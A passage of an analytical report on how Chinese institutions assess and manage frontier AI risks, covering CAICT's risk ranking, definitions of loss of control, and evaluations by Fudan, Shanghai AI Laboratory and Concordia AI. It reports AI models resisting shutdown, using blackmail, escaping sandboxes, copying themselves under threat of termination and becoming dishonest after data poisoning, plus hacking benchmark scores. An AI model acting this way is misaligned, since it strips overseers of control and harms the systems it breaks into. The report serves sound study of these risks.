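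The ranking leaves out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed these risks. The omission therefore doesn't show that CAICT considers them unimportant. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned in a journal essay that models stripped of their safeguards make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

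CAICT treats AI self-awareness and "alignment resistance", in which a model resists efforts to bring its behaviour into line with human wishes, as the two "frontier risks" of models. It cited AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language as an example of self-awareness. This is weak evidence, because machines without self-awareness, such as fax machines, also exchange signals that people don't understand.

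### Low likelihood against high severity

CAICT's reasoning makes sense for a ministry with a limited number of inspectors. If a hospital's chatbot leaks patient records, people suffer now, and engineers know how to restrict access. Inspectors can't examine AGI because it doesn't exist yet. CAICT still recommended monitoring the danger over the long term and making technical preparations as AI becomes more capable.

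But two of the three variables, likelihood and maturity, overlap. AGI is unlikely to escape control soon largely because the technology is immature, so counting both lowers the risk's score twice for the same reason. Without the maturity scores in the table, data leaks would score 10 and loss of control 5, instead of 50 and 5. CAICT could defend including maturity on the grounds that it also indicates how much anyone can do about a risk today. That would be a good reason to postpone detailed rules for AGI, but not research into controlling it.

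A scale from 1 to 5 also hides how much worse some outcomes are than others. In the table, an AGI escaping control is rated only two and a half times as severe as a data leak, although such an AGI could kill millions of people. Suppose a leak causes 1 unit of harm and happens ten times a year, while loss of control would cause 10 million units and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is then 10 units a year from leaks and 100 from loss of control, so loss of control should come first even though it almost certainly won't happen next year.

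This calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected harm from the catastrophe falls to 1 unit and leaks again rank first. A ministry could reasonably refuse to base its budget on such a guess, but it would still have to decide how much to spend on a danger it can't rule out.

The risk's ranking also depends on the period considered. CAICT judged the danger unlikely in the near term. Over fifteen years, an assessor might raise its likelihood score to 3 and its maturity score to 4, giving a product of 60 and putting it ahead of leaks. Preparation time matters just as much. If reliable ways to control AGI take ten years to develop and AGI is ten years away, the work is urgent today, however small the danger is this year.

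Some Chinese scholars prefer to plan for the worst case. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, asks in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* what an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident would require. Weng proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems that keep working when one part fails. The severity of a possible accident would largely determine how strong the safeguards should be. But almost any technology has an imaginable worst case, so regulators would still need to judge likelihood to decide which worst cases to plan for.

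Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions that prevent abuse. This would let the government prepare without first settling how likely the danger is. Creating the power in advance would do little harm if the danger never came, but it would help only if officials noticed the danger in time, which requires the monitoring that CAICT recommends.

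Engineers have also tried to make risk grading more systematic. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues (2026) had AI and human experts break down real safety incidents, then sorted the risks of language models into high, medium and low using an adapted version of DREAD, a scoring method from software security. The original DREAD scores attacks on criteria such as how much damage they do and how easily they can be repeated. Using real incidents makes the grades easier to check, but gives little help in assessing a catastrophe that has never happened.

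### CAICT's position in 2026

CAICT does not seem to have revised the ranking in 2026, but it has begun to treat some kinds of uncontrolled behaviour as a present problem.

Its next report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (CAICT, 2026), came out in January and focuses on what companies can do. It contains no new ranking. Its short- and medium-term priorities are tracing AI-generated content, making AI decisions easier to explain, improving management within companies and testing safety for particular industries. Only the closing paragraph, on the distant future, discusses AI that surpasses humans and may become self-aware. CAICT considers it highly uncertain whether such systems would behave in line with humanity's core interests.

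The same report includes evidence that could support a higher ranking. As examples of unpredictable behaviour, CAICT cited an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid a shutdown. CAICT also acknowledged that its analysis covers only current technology and known risks, and that the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. The earlier "low" rating is therefore less certain than it looks in the ranking, though none of this shows that loss of control is likely.

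The report probably reflects more than one agency's view. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists the industry ministry, the police ministry and CAICT among the affiliations of the report's four authors.

In February, CAICT expanded its AI safety benchmark to include loss of control, deception, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, AI Safety in China reported. This partly revived earlier interests. According to ChinAI, the first version, from April 2024, covered an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but a May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations. The new benchmark is evidence that CAICT is preparing for these dangers, but not that it now considers them more likely, since an institution can test for a danger it thinks unlikely.

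The best guide to CAICT's more recent thinking is Hu Naying's *AI越界警示* (2026), an article that Xinhua's daily newspaper published on 28 October. Hu is a deputy director of the safety governance department at CAICT's AI institute. She sees a clear gap between what AI can do and the safeguards that restrain it, and she wants China to act before the danger spreads widely. However, she writes that the year's incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, still less that it is conscious.

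Hu uses the term "behavioural boundary-crossing" (行为越界) for AI that goes beyond its task or its permissions. CAICT repeated some of the reported tests and found that some frontier models did attack real systems under specific conditions. Hu warns against treating all such cases alike, since looking up public test answers does far less harm than breaking into a working system. Some of the tests also ran without the safeguards that ordinary users would have.

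She traces the problem to three mismatches:

- Developers reward a model for completing its task but pay too little attention to how it does so.
- Operators rely on instructions where they need technical barriers. A prompt that forbids internet access does not disconnect the machine.
- Evaluators test a model once, although a new tool or wider permissions can change what it does.

Hu therefore recommends independent tests before highly autonomous models are released, new tests after major changes, and clear responsibility for dangerous training and testing. The last proposal would cover work inside laboratories, where most of China's binding rules do not yet apply.

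Her article effectively separates two dangers that the 2025 ranking combined. Agents that exceed their permissions already exist, so they might score 3 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 5 for maturity. The product, 60, would put them above data leaks. AGI that permanently escapes human control could stay at 5. CAICT can thus become much more worried about agents without changing its view of AGI.

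An incident in China two weeks earlier made this separation more useful. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线* reports that agents apparently running on Tencent's cloud left their sandbox and tried 2,818 times to get data from Alibaba's map service. Most attempts failed. Tencent confirmed that third-party models had browsed the web unexpectedly, but found no evidence that they had deliberately targeted the service or worked together. Tencent replied on 16 October, the same day the State Council called for stronger assessment of AI risks. The incident suggests that minor boundary-crossing in China is more likely than previously thought, but it is hardly evidence that a catastrophe is near.

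### What counts as loss of control

Estimates of how likely loss of control is depend on how the term is defined. On 20 January 2026, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, published a glossary entry on the term by Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li found no established Chinese definition of loss of control as applied to AI and proposed one. Under his definition, people have lost control of an AI system if it does not operate according to the goals they intended, or if they can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

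The "or" makes this definition very broad. Like 失控 in everyday use, it covers a faulty machine that someone can still switch off. It also covers an agent that does exactly what its owner wanted but has moved to servers the owner can't reach. Most researchers would find the second case more alarming.

Tsinghua CISS also lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, an item Li took from Framework 2.0. American negotiators would probably call this misuse, so they could discuss "loss of control" at length before realizing that the Chinese side meant something else.

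The difference affects what the United States and China would report through their incident channel. If they had to report every system that disobeys its instructions, thousands of trivial errors could obscure a serious incident. A rule covering only systems that both disobey and resist intervention would miss the obedient agent on unreachable servers. Negotiators could avoid much of this problem by listing events that both sides can observe, such as an agent that keeps running after its operator has tried to stop it.

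A shared definition of loss of control would also make speeches easier to interpret. Xi's July 2026 address contained his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI, according to a contributor to the DigiChina forum. He had used similar language about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. The contributor could not tell from the speech or other policy signals whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the sense that safety researchers do.

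Li suggests borrowing two tests from international law, which courts have used to decide when a state controls an armed group or particular people:

- **Overall control** means that a state organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, as well as paying, training or equipping it.
- **Effective control** requires proof that the state directly ordered the act in question.

The overall control and effective control tests give opposite answers for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI created the agents, equipped them and set up the exercise, so by analogy it had overall control. But it did not order them to break into Hugging Face, so it lacked effective control of that act. Overall control seems the better basis for responsibility, because otherwise a company could escape blame by giving vague instructions.

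Neither test works well as a measure of safety. Courts apply them after the event to decide who is responsible, while an operator needs to know whether the system will stop when told to. A company can be fully responsible for an agent that it cannot stop. Li's entry also includes a diagram in which risk rises as control declines from absolute to none. This is more useful for safety because it treats control as a matter of degree, but negotiators would still have to agree at what point a warning is due.

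### Warnings from security analysts

In a 2025 interview on technological competition between China and the United States, Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, named two global dangers, according to Concordia AI's summary. One is losing control of advanced AI systems that learn by themselves, a risk she noted the UN Secretary-General had compared to pandemics. The other is that uncertainty about new technology leads great powers to misjudge each other and drift into a confrontation they can't contain, especially if they have no effective way to manage crises.

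The two dangers could reinforce each other. If agents from an American laboratory escaped during a test and began probing a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese security officers would see an attack from the United States and might not believe that nobody had ordered it. Li Yan's argument therefore supports crisis communication even if a runaway superintelligence is very unlikely.

Much of her interview criticises American policy. She accused Washington of building cognitive warfare into its military planning since 2015 and of treating China as it once treated the Soviet Union and Japan. She described China's approach as self-reliance, openness and supervision of risks. Her warning about losing control was part of this argument for China's position, and the interview doesn't show how seriously the Ministry of State Security takes it. But she could have criticised the United States without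 mentioning uncontrollable AI, so it is more plausible that she takes the danger seriously.

### Military AI and people in command

At the United Nations, China has mostly discussed military AI as a problem between states. In a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that AI must remain under human control at all times. He asked the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision, and to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists. At the same meeting, the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. A year later, Sun Lei appealed for caution and added strategic miscalculation to China's concerns.

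The government's arms-control white paper of November 2025 also calls for human control of weapons, with quality checks and plans for when something goes wrong. These requirements are sensible for unreliable systems, but keeping a person in charge is harder than it sounds. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike recommended by a program is formally in command, but has no time to check whether the program has mistaken a school bus for a missile launcher. To have real control, the officer would need more time, an independent source of information or permission to do nothing.

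China's commitment is most specific on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The affirmation does not cover earlier stages, in which AI might misread radar signals or produce a false warning of an attack, and leaders might then decide based on false information.

Diplomatic statements and white papers show the position China wants other states to see. They are poor evidence of how officers in the People's Liberation Army judge the reliability of their own systems, or of how much authority they would give a machine in a war. Armies may also delegate decisions to AI, whether or not they trust it, because they fear that the enemy will act faster.

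Many proposals for controlling military and other dangerous AI draw on the history of nuclear weapons. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) object to this comparison in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. Both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and a state research fund supported their work. They argue that people who call both technologies disruptive often overlook how differently the two work. For instance, inspectors flying over a country can count missile silos but not copies of a program.

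Su and Jia also warn against seeing China and the United States as the new Cold War rivals, because this neglects everyone else. This objection is particularly strong for open-weight models, because an agreement between Washington and Beijing would do little to restrain a militia in a third country that had already downloaded one. Su and Jia still want global cooperation, but in a form that suits AI and takes account of the competition between the two countries.

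## Experiments and model evaluations by Chinese researchers

Rankings of AI risks, including CAICT's, depend on judgments about what AI systems can do. Chinese researchers have measured some of these capabilities directly, testing whether models can break into computers, change people's opinions, deceive their testers or copy themselves. They have tested American models as well as Chinese ones. Some of the results support weaker conclusions than their headlines suggest.

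### A growing field

Concordia AI collected Chinese papers on frontier AI safety from April 2023 to May 2024, roughly 130 in total. Its report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), gives an average of nearly 15 papers a month for the last six months of that period, up from 6 a month in the previous seven. Concordia AI released the latest edition in July 2026, so the 2024 figures describe the field's early growth, not its present size.

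The count covers papers that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and dealt with large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. It leaves out much relevant work, such as papers on fooling small image classifiers, even if the same method works on larger systems. It also includes subjects that have little to do with runaway AI, such as watermarks for AI-written text, so not all of the 15 papers counted each month are about loss of control.

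Concordia AI also identified 11 key research groups, most of them at universities. To qualify, a group needed a researcher listed among the last two or three authors on at least three of the papers, since those authors often guided the work. The previous list, from October 2023, had 13 groups, but its criteria were less strict. It is also debatable which groups count as Chinese, since one of the 11 belongs to Microsoft and the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were based in the United States.

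The most popular subject was alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Few papers tried to explain how frontier models work inside, partly because the count excluded work on smaller models, where researchers usually study this. Some groups were testing for dangers a few months before TC260 described them in the first edition of its Framework. Tianjin University's OpenEval, for example, covered self-awareness and power-seeking.

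Other researchers have since tried to stop people from retraining open-weight models to answer dangerous questions. Concordia AI reports that a team at South China University of Technology taught models to answer such questions with harmless, irrelevant text, for example by explaining how to make coffee when asked how to build a bomb. If someone then retrains the model for malicious purposes, its general ability to follow instructions breaks down. Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities instead tried to erase dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that retraining could not recover it. Both teams reported better results than existing methods, but they could only test against attacks they had thought of.

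A group from Peking University, Stanford, Princeton and other universities tested the safeguards of AI models that design proteins, using 429 known toxins and viral proteins. The group's attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) presented a broader set of tests for frontier risks in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Most of them work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One is Zeng Yi, who wants safety to come before superintelligence.

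### Can AI systems copy themselves?

In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University announced that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. They built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). A trial counted as a success if the agent created a separate, running copy of itself. The Llama agent succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. In a larger study in March 2025, 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

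The researchers gave these agents the goal of replicating and the tools to do it. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence, but the Fudan team showed that a language model could work out the necessary steps without a person's help. This does not establish whether a model would try to replicate without being given that goal.

An agent that tried to escape would also need a computer to run on and a way to keep its access to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these skills with a benchmark called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate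 in practice or would try to do so spontaneously.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has studied whether models are inclined to replicate themselves, as well as whether they can. According to Concordia AI, researchers placed 21 models in two situations that might lead a model to copy itself spontaneously: a sudden heavy load on the system and a reduction in the model's operating resources. The researchers recorded whether each model recognised the need to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a working copy and checked that the copy had solved the problem. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

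Self-copying is more worrying when a model's own resources are shrinking than when traffic is rising. Cloud services routinely start extra copies of a program when traffic rises, so a model that does the same may be managing the service competently, though without permission. A model that copies itself because its resources are shrinking may be putting its own survival ahead of its owner's interests. The combined figure of "more than half" does not separate the two situations. In its next round of tests, the laboratory added a harsher situation in which the model faces repeated threats of termination.

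### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The self-replication tests belong to a wider programme. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier AI risks, which they have since updated. The laboratory's website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts the risks by where the threat comes from:

- **Misuse** comes from malicious people outside.
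- **Loss of control** comes from a model's own tendency to undermine control.
- **Accidents** come from human error or a model's misjudgment, for example in a power station.
- **Systemic risks** come from a poor fit between AI and the institutions around it.

The laboratory also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually give it up. A hospital loses control passively if its doctors stop checking an AI's prescriptions, even if the AI works exactly as it should. Laboratory tests can reveal whether a model undermines oversight, but not whether people will give it up, because that depends on the people who use the model.

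A red line in the framework marks an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to such an outcome. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes one red line for biology: "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Developers can test a model's biological knowledge and laboratory skills to judge how close it comes to this red line.

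The lines divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

Testers place a model in a zone by considering where people will use it, who might cause harm with it and what it can do. Suppose a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures as well as an expert biologist can. Testers might leave it in the green zone if only supervised researchers have access, but move it to yellow, with the same test score, if anyone can use it and it rarely refuses dangerous requests. The zone depends partly on the testers' judgment about the world outside the laboratory, so two careful teams could disagree about the same model.

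The Fudan team said that models had crossed the red line for self-replication, but a few months later the laboratory found that no model had crossed any red line. These results can look contradictory because the two groups used the term differently. The Fudan team counted the line as crossed once a model had made a working copy of itself, while the laboratory reserves red for a danger that would justify suspending the model.

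The framework needs adjusting for open-weight models because several of its safeguards depend on the developer being able to monitor users or withdraw a release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) kept the red and yellow lines but recommended more cautious triggers for capability tests before an open release. They also added society's resilience as a fourth consideration. For instance, a model that finds software flaws does less damage where hospitals install security updates promptly.

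Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.ai, left loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse. They found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk, and promised to add it if such evidence appeared. The omission is debatable, because nobody can withdraw an open model if it turns out to resist shutdown. Tse and colleagues recognise the same problem in their discussion of accidents, where they warn that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to many applications whose developers may never install the correction.

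### Where the models ended up

Shanghai AI Lab published its first full set of results, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in July 2025. The lab assessed 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers. No model reached the red zone in any area.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
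| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

The laboratory's biological and chemical tests measured what models know and how often they refuse to share it. The results do not establish that the models are dangerous, because a model that can answer exam questions about viruses may still be of little help to a beginner doing experiments. The laboratory said that stronger claims would require detailed study of how an attack could actually happen.

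The good result for uncontrolled AI research provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement, because the test checked whether a model secretly pursues another objective while appearing to accept its developers'. An honest, obedient model that could do a year of AI research in a month would pass, even though it could start an intelligence explosion. To detect that danger, the laboratory would have to measure how much AI research a model can do by itself.

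Shanghai AI Lab also found that safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling among newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) followed this up with 13 models available by the end of January. It updated the tests in five areas, but its overview no longer gives a coloured zone for each area, so it is hard to tell whether models have moved closer to the red lines.

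Their results on hacking are the most detailed. They tested ten models on PACEbench, a set of 32 isolated exercises based on real software flaws. A model has five attempts at each exercise and succeeds if it finds a hidden piece of text in at least one of them. The overall score gives more weight to attacks involving several machines. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.335 out of 1:

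| Type of exercise | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw on one machine | 0.590 | 0.2 | 0.118 |
| Several machines, often with secure ones among them | 0.370 | 0.3 | 0.111 |
| A chain of attacks from one machine to the next | 0.133 | 0.3 | 0.040 |
| A machine behind a modern firewall | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 |

Claude solved 10 of the 17 single-machine exercises, for a score of 0.590. It did much worse when it first had to find the vulnerable machines. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second overall with 0.280. The best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-max with 0.190, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored only 0.063. In the longest exercise, no model got from the first machine to the final target.

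Liu and colleagues write that no model succeeded in any of the three firewall exercises, but their table gives Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333, which means one success each. If the text is right, Claude's total should be about 0.27. They also name ByteDance's Seed-OSS as the worst performer with 0.075, although the table shows lower scores for Kimi K2 and xAI's Grok 4. These errors don't change the general picture, but the firewall discrepancy matters because it leaves unclear whether any of the models can sometimes pass a modern defence.

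The results also became outdated quickly. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models of January 2026 could not do the planning needed for a complex, layered network. By July, OpenAI's agents had left their sandboxes and broken into Hugging Face. Those agents used newer models and worked in large numbers, so the intrusion does not refute that conclusion. But by then the February report was no longer a sound basis for deciding how securely to isolate agents.

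The new experiments on deception tested how little bad training data it takes to make a model dishonest. When between 1% and 5% of the data was flawed, the model became dishonest in unrelated subjects too. Removing some of the flawed data improved honesty only slightly, so developers would have to prevent the contamination rather than reduce it.

The team studied uncontrolled AI research using agents that change themselves by storing memories and building tools. Such agents can pick up bad habits, a problem the team calls "misevolution". For instance, an agent praised for closing customer complaints quickly might remember that refunding everyone works best, and keep doing so long after it has become expensive. Reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. This experiment is closer to recursive self-improvement than the 2025 test was, because the agent's own activity changes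 how it behaves later. However, an agent that acquires bad habits is not necessarily getting better at AI research.

The team observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, an online community for agents, and found no clear sign that interacting there made them less safe. New training reduced the effect of manipulative arguments on models by up to 62%. For cybersecurity, the researchers had one AI attack a system while another repaired it. They counted a repair as genuine only if the attack failed and the service still worked, because shutting down a service also stops attacks.

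### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports came out seven months apart. Concordia AI tries to follow trends more closely with its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, a website that tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, is on the third quarter of 2025.

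For each area, Concordia AI gives a model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index. One simplified way to combine the two scores is to multiply capability by the share of safety that is missing. An imaginary model that scores 60 out of 100 for hacking ability and 80 for safety lacks 20% of the possible safety, so its index is 60 × 0.2 = 12. If the next version scores 90 for hacking ability, its index rises to 18 even though its safety score is still 80. If the developer also raises the safety score to 90, the index drops to 9, making the new version less risky than the first despite its greater capability.

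Concordia AI found that reasoning models, like the second model, were far more capable than others but no safer. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families resembled the third model, with high ability and consistently low risk. The indices of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks rose early and then fell.

The highest index reached by any model rose within a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Because these figures track the highest index so far, they can't fall, and a single careless release can raise one. They are useful for judging the risk from terrorists, who can choose the model that suits them, but they are a much weaker guide to how risky the typical model is.

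The individual tests are easier to interpret. On a test of exploiting software flaws, the top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. Four models outperformed human experts at finding errors in biological laboratory procedures. Safeguards did not keep up with these capabilities. On one set of harmful biological questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

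The loss-of-control results depend partly on an honesty test, in which only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but the connection is loose because some forms of dishonesty, such as praising a bad poem, don't make a model harder to switch off.

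In May 2026 Concordia AI summed up its first-quarter report with the headline "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". A plausible reason for the difference is that misuse safeguards are technically easier to train. A developer can collect thousands of questions about nerve gas and train a model to refuse them, but training a model not to deceive people requires knowing when it is being deceptive. The difference also matters for the index, because a model becomes riskier if its capability rises while its safety stays the same, even if its developer does nothing worse than before.

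Concordia AI launched the second version of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference. Three weeks later it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This rise may not be directly comparable with the increases of 2025, because a new version can bring new tests or a different formula, and either could raise an index even if the models had stayed the same.

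The index also doesn't account for people removing the safeguards from open-weight models, because the safety score describes a model as its developer released it. In 2025, open-weight models were generally about as safe as closed ones by this measure, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. If someone removes all the safeguards from the imaginary model with an index of 9, its safety score falls from 90 to 0 and its index rises to 90.

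### CAICT's tests of coding models

The most official of these tests come from CAICT. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source models that write code. ChinAI reports that nine were Alibaba's, four Zhipu's and two DeepSeek's. CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

CAICT's testers posed as non-experts who wanted to attack a computer system. According to Concordia AI, they obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when the testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

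CAICT, a government-affiliated institution, published these poor results about some of China's best-known AI companies. But the results don't show how much danger the models add, because beginners can also find attack code online, and code for a flaw that everyone fixed years ago is harmless. To measure the added danger, CAICT would need to compare beginners who use a model with beginners who use only a search engine. Running the same test on American models would also help, since the published results don't show whether Chinese safeguards are worse than others.

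CAICT withheld most of the models' names when it reported individual results. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but a bank that wants to avoid the two high-risk models can't tell which they are. Outsiders also can't repeat the test on the same model or find out whether its developer has fixed the problem.

CAICT's other tests better show its priorities. ChinAI reports that all fifteen models CAICT tested for hallucinations produced false statements more than 10% of the time. Working with Ant Group, CAICT also found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content security risk. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. The coding tests show that CAICT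 also takes misuse for cyberattacks seriously, but they are not evidence of concern about loss of control, because a person asked for the harmful code in every case.

CAICT promised to issue certificates and publish results for its next round of tests, in June and July 2026. The programme again covers coding models, along with AI smartphones and automated security testing of agents. Certificates are a good incentive for careful companies to take part, but careless ones can decline. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory has suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results. That would require testers to agree on what they measure and to name the models they test.

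Developers of frontier models have no general legal duty to do any of this testing. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's rules for frontier AI do not require developers to regularly try to make their own models misbehave. The system relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government in time.

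## What Chinese AI companies do about frontier risks

Most of what Chinese AI companies do about frontier risks is voluntary, since they have no general legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities. They have signed joint promises that outsiders can hardly check. Three companies promised to publish detailed safety rules but had not done so by the end of 2025. In 2026, though, Z.ai delayed publishing a model's weights because of the model's hacking ability, and Moonshot limited the use of Kimi for cyberattacks.

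### The industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the signatories promised to assess models and services before release and to keep testing them afterwards. The tests include red teaming, in which testers attack a model to try to make it misbehave, and "alignment checks", which examine whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The companies also promised to set up a procedure for handling vulnerabilities and to fix them promptly.

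These promises leave companies a lot of discretion. If a company discovers before a launch that its model can guide a beginner through an attack on a water utility, its promise calls for "timely measures for remediation", but the company can decide what counts as timely and whether to launch in the meantime. The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote don't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop.

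The signatories adopted a new version at the World AI Conference in July 2025, in a session that CnAISDA convened. Five new companies joined them. The new text asks companies to "strengthen the assessment" of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. Such misuse would include a terrorist using a model to design a virus, but not a model resisting its developer.

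Outsiders have little evidence on whether companies keep these promises. Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. These tests may well have influenced what DeepSeek released, but outsiders cannot tell. Independent testing provides only some of the missing evidence. For example, CAICT's tests of coding models dealt with malicious users, not models that escape control.

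### Policies with capability thresholds

In a frontier safety policy, a developer publishes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and says in advance what it will do if a model has them, which is more demanding than a general promise. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Its policy now has thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for AI that does AI research by itself, and OpenAI's has one for AI self-improvement. A Chinese company with a similar threshold for AI research would have to decide, before the question became urgent, how much of its research to hand over to AI.

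At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined 17 others in promising to write such policies. They pledged to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three Chinese companies has published the framework it promised. Five of the other 17 signatories have not published theirs either.

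The difference between Chinese and American companies extends beyond these three cases. Siddiqui and colleagues, whose study Zhang and colleagues cite, compared more than 40 policy documents from the two countries in their original languages. They found that American laboratories define "dangerous capabilities" and test for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge these practices but have not yet adopted them systematically.

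Publishing a policy does not guarantee good conduct, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 such policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Their plans for loss of control were especially thin and mostly described research they hoped to do.

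Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. But because the commitment was public, outsiders noticed and criticised the change. They can't do that when a company drops an unpublished rule, which is a good reason to want Chinese companies to publish their rules, even if the first versions are vague.

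### A place for thresholds in China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua, Fudan and other universities want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies and tests for catastrophic risks. They argue that this would fit a system officials already use. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, and TC260's guideline on AI incidents follows the same phases.

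The proposal could work as follows for a company that is training a model with strong hacking skills:

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Before training, the company publishes a rule. If the model can take over a simulated power company's network without help, only approved security firms may use it, and the weights must stay on specially protected computers. The company also agrees with the government on whom to call in an emergency.
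2. **Monitoring and early warning.** The company tests the model at fixed intervals. A half-trained version completes four of the attack's five steps, so the company prepares the safeguards before the model can complete the fifth. After release, it watches for suspicious requests, and cloud providers look for copies of the model that nobody authorised.
3. **Response and rescue.** An agent built on the model copies itself to rented servers. The company cuts off access, for its own staff too if necessary, and reports the incident. The cloud provider shuts down the servers.
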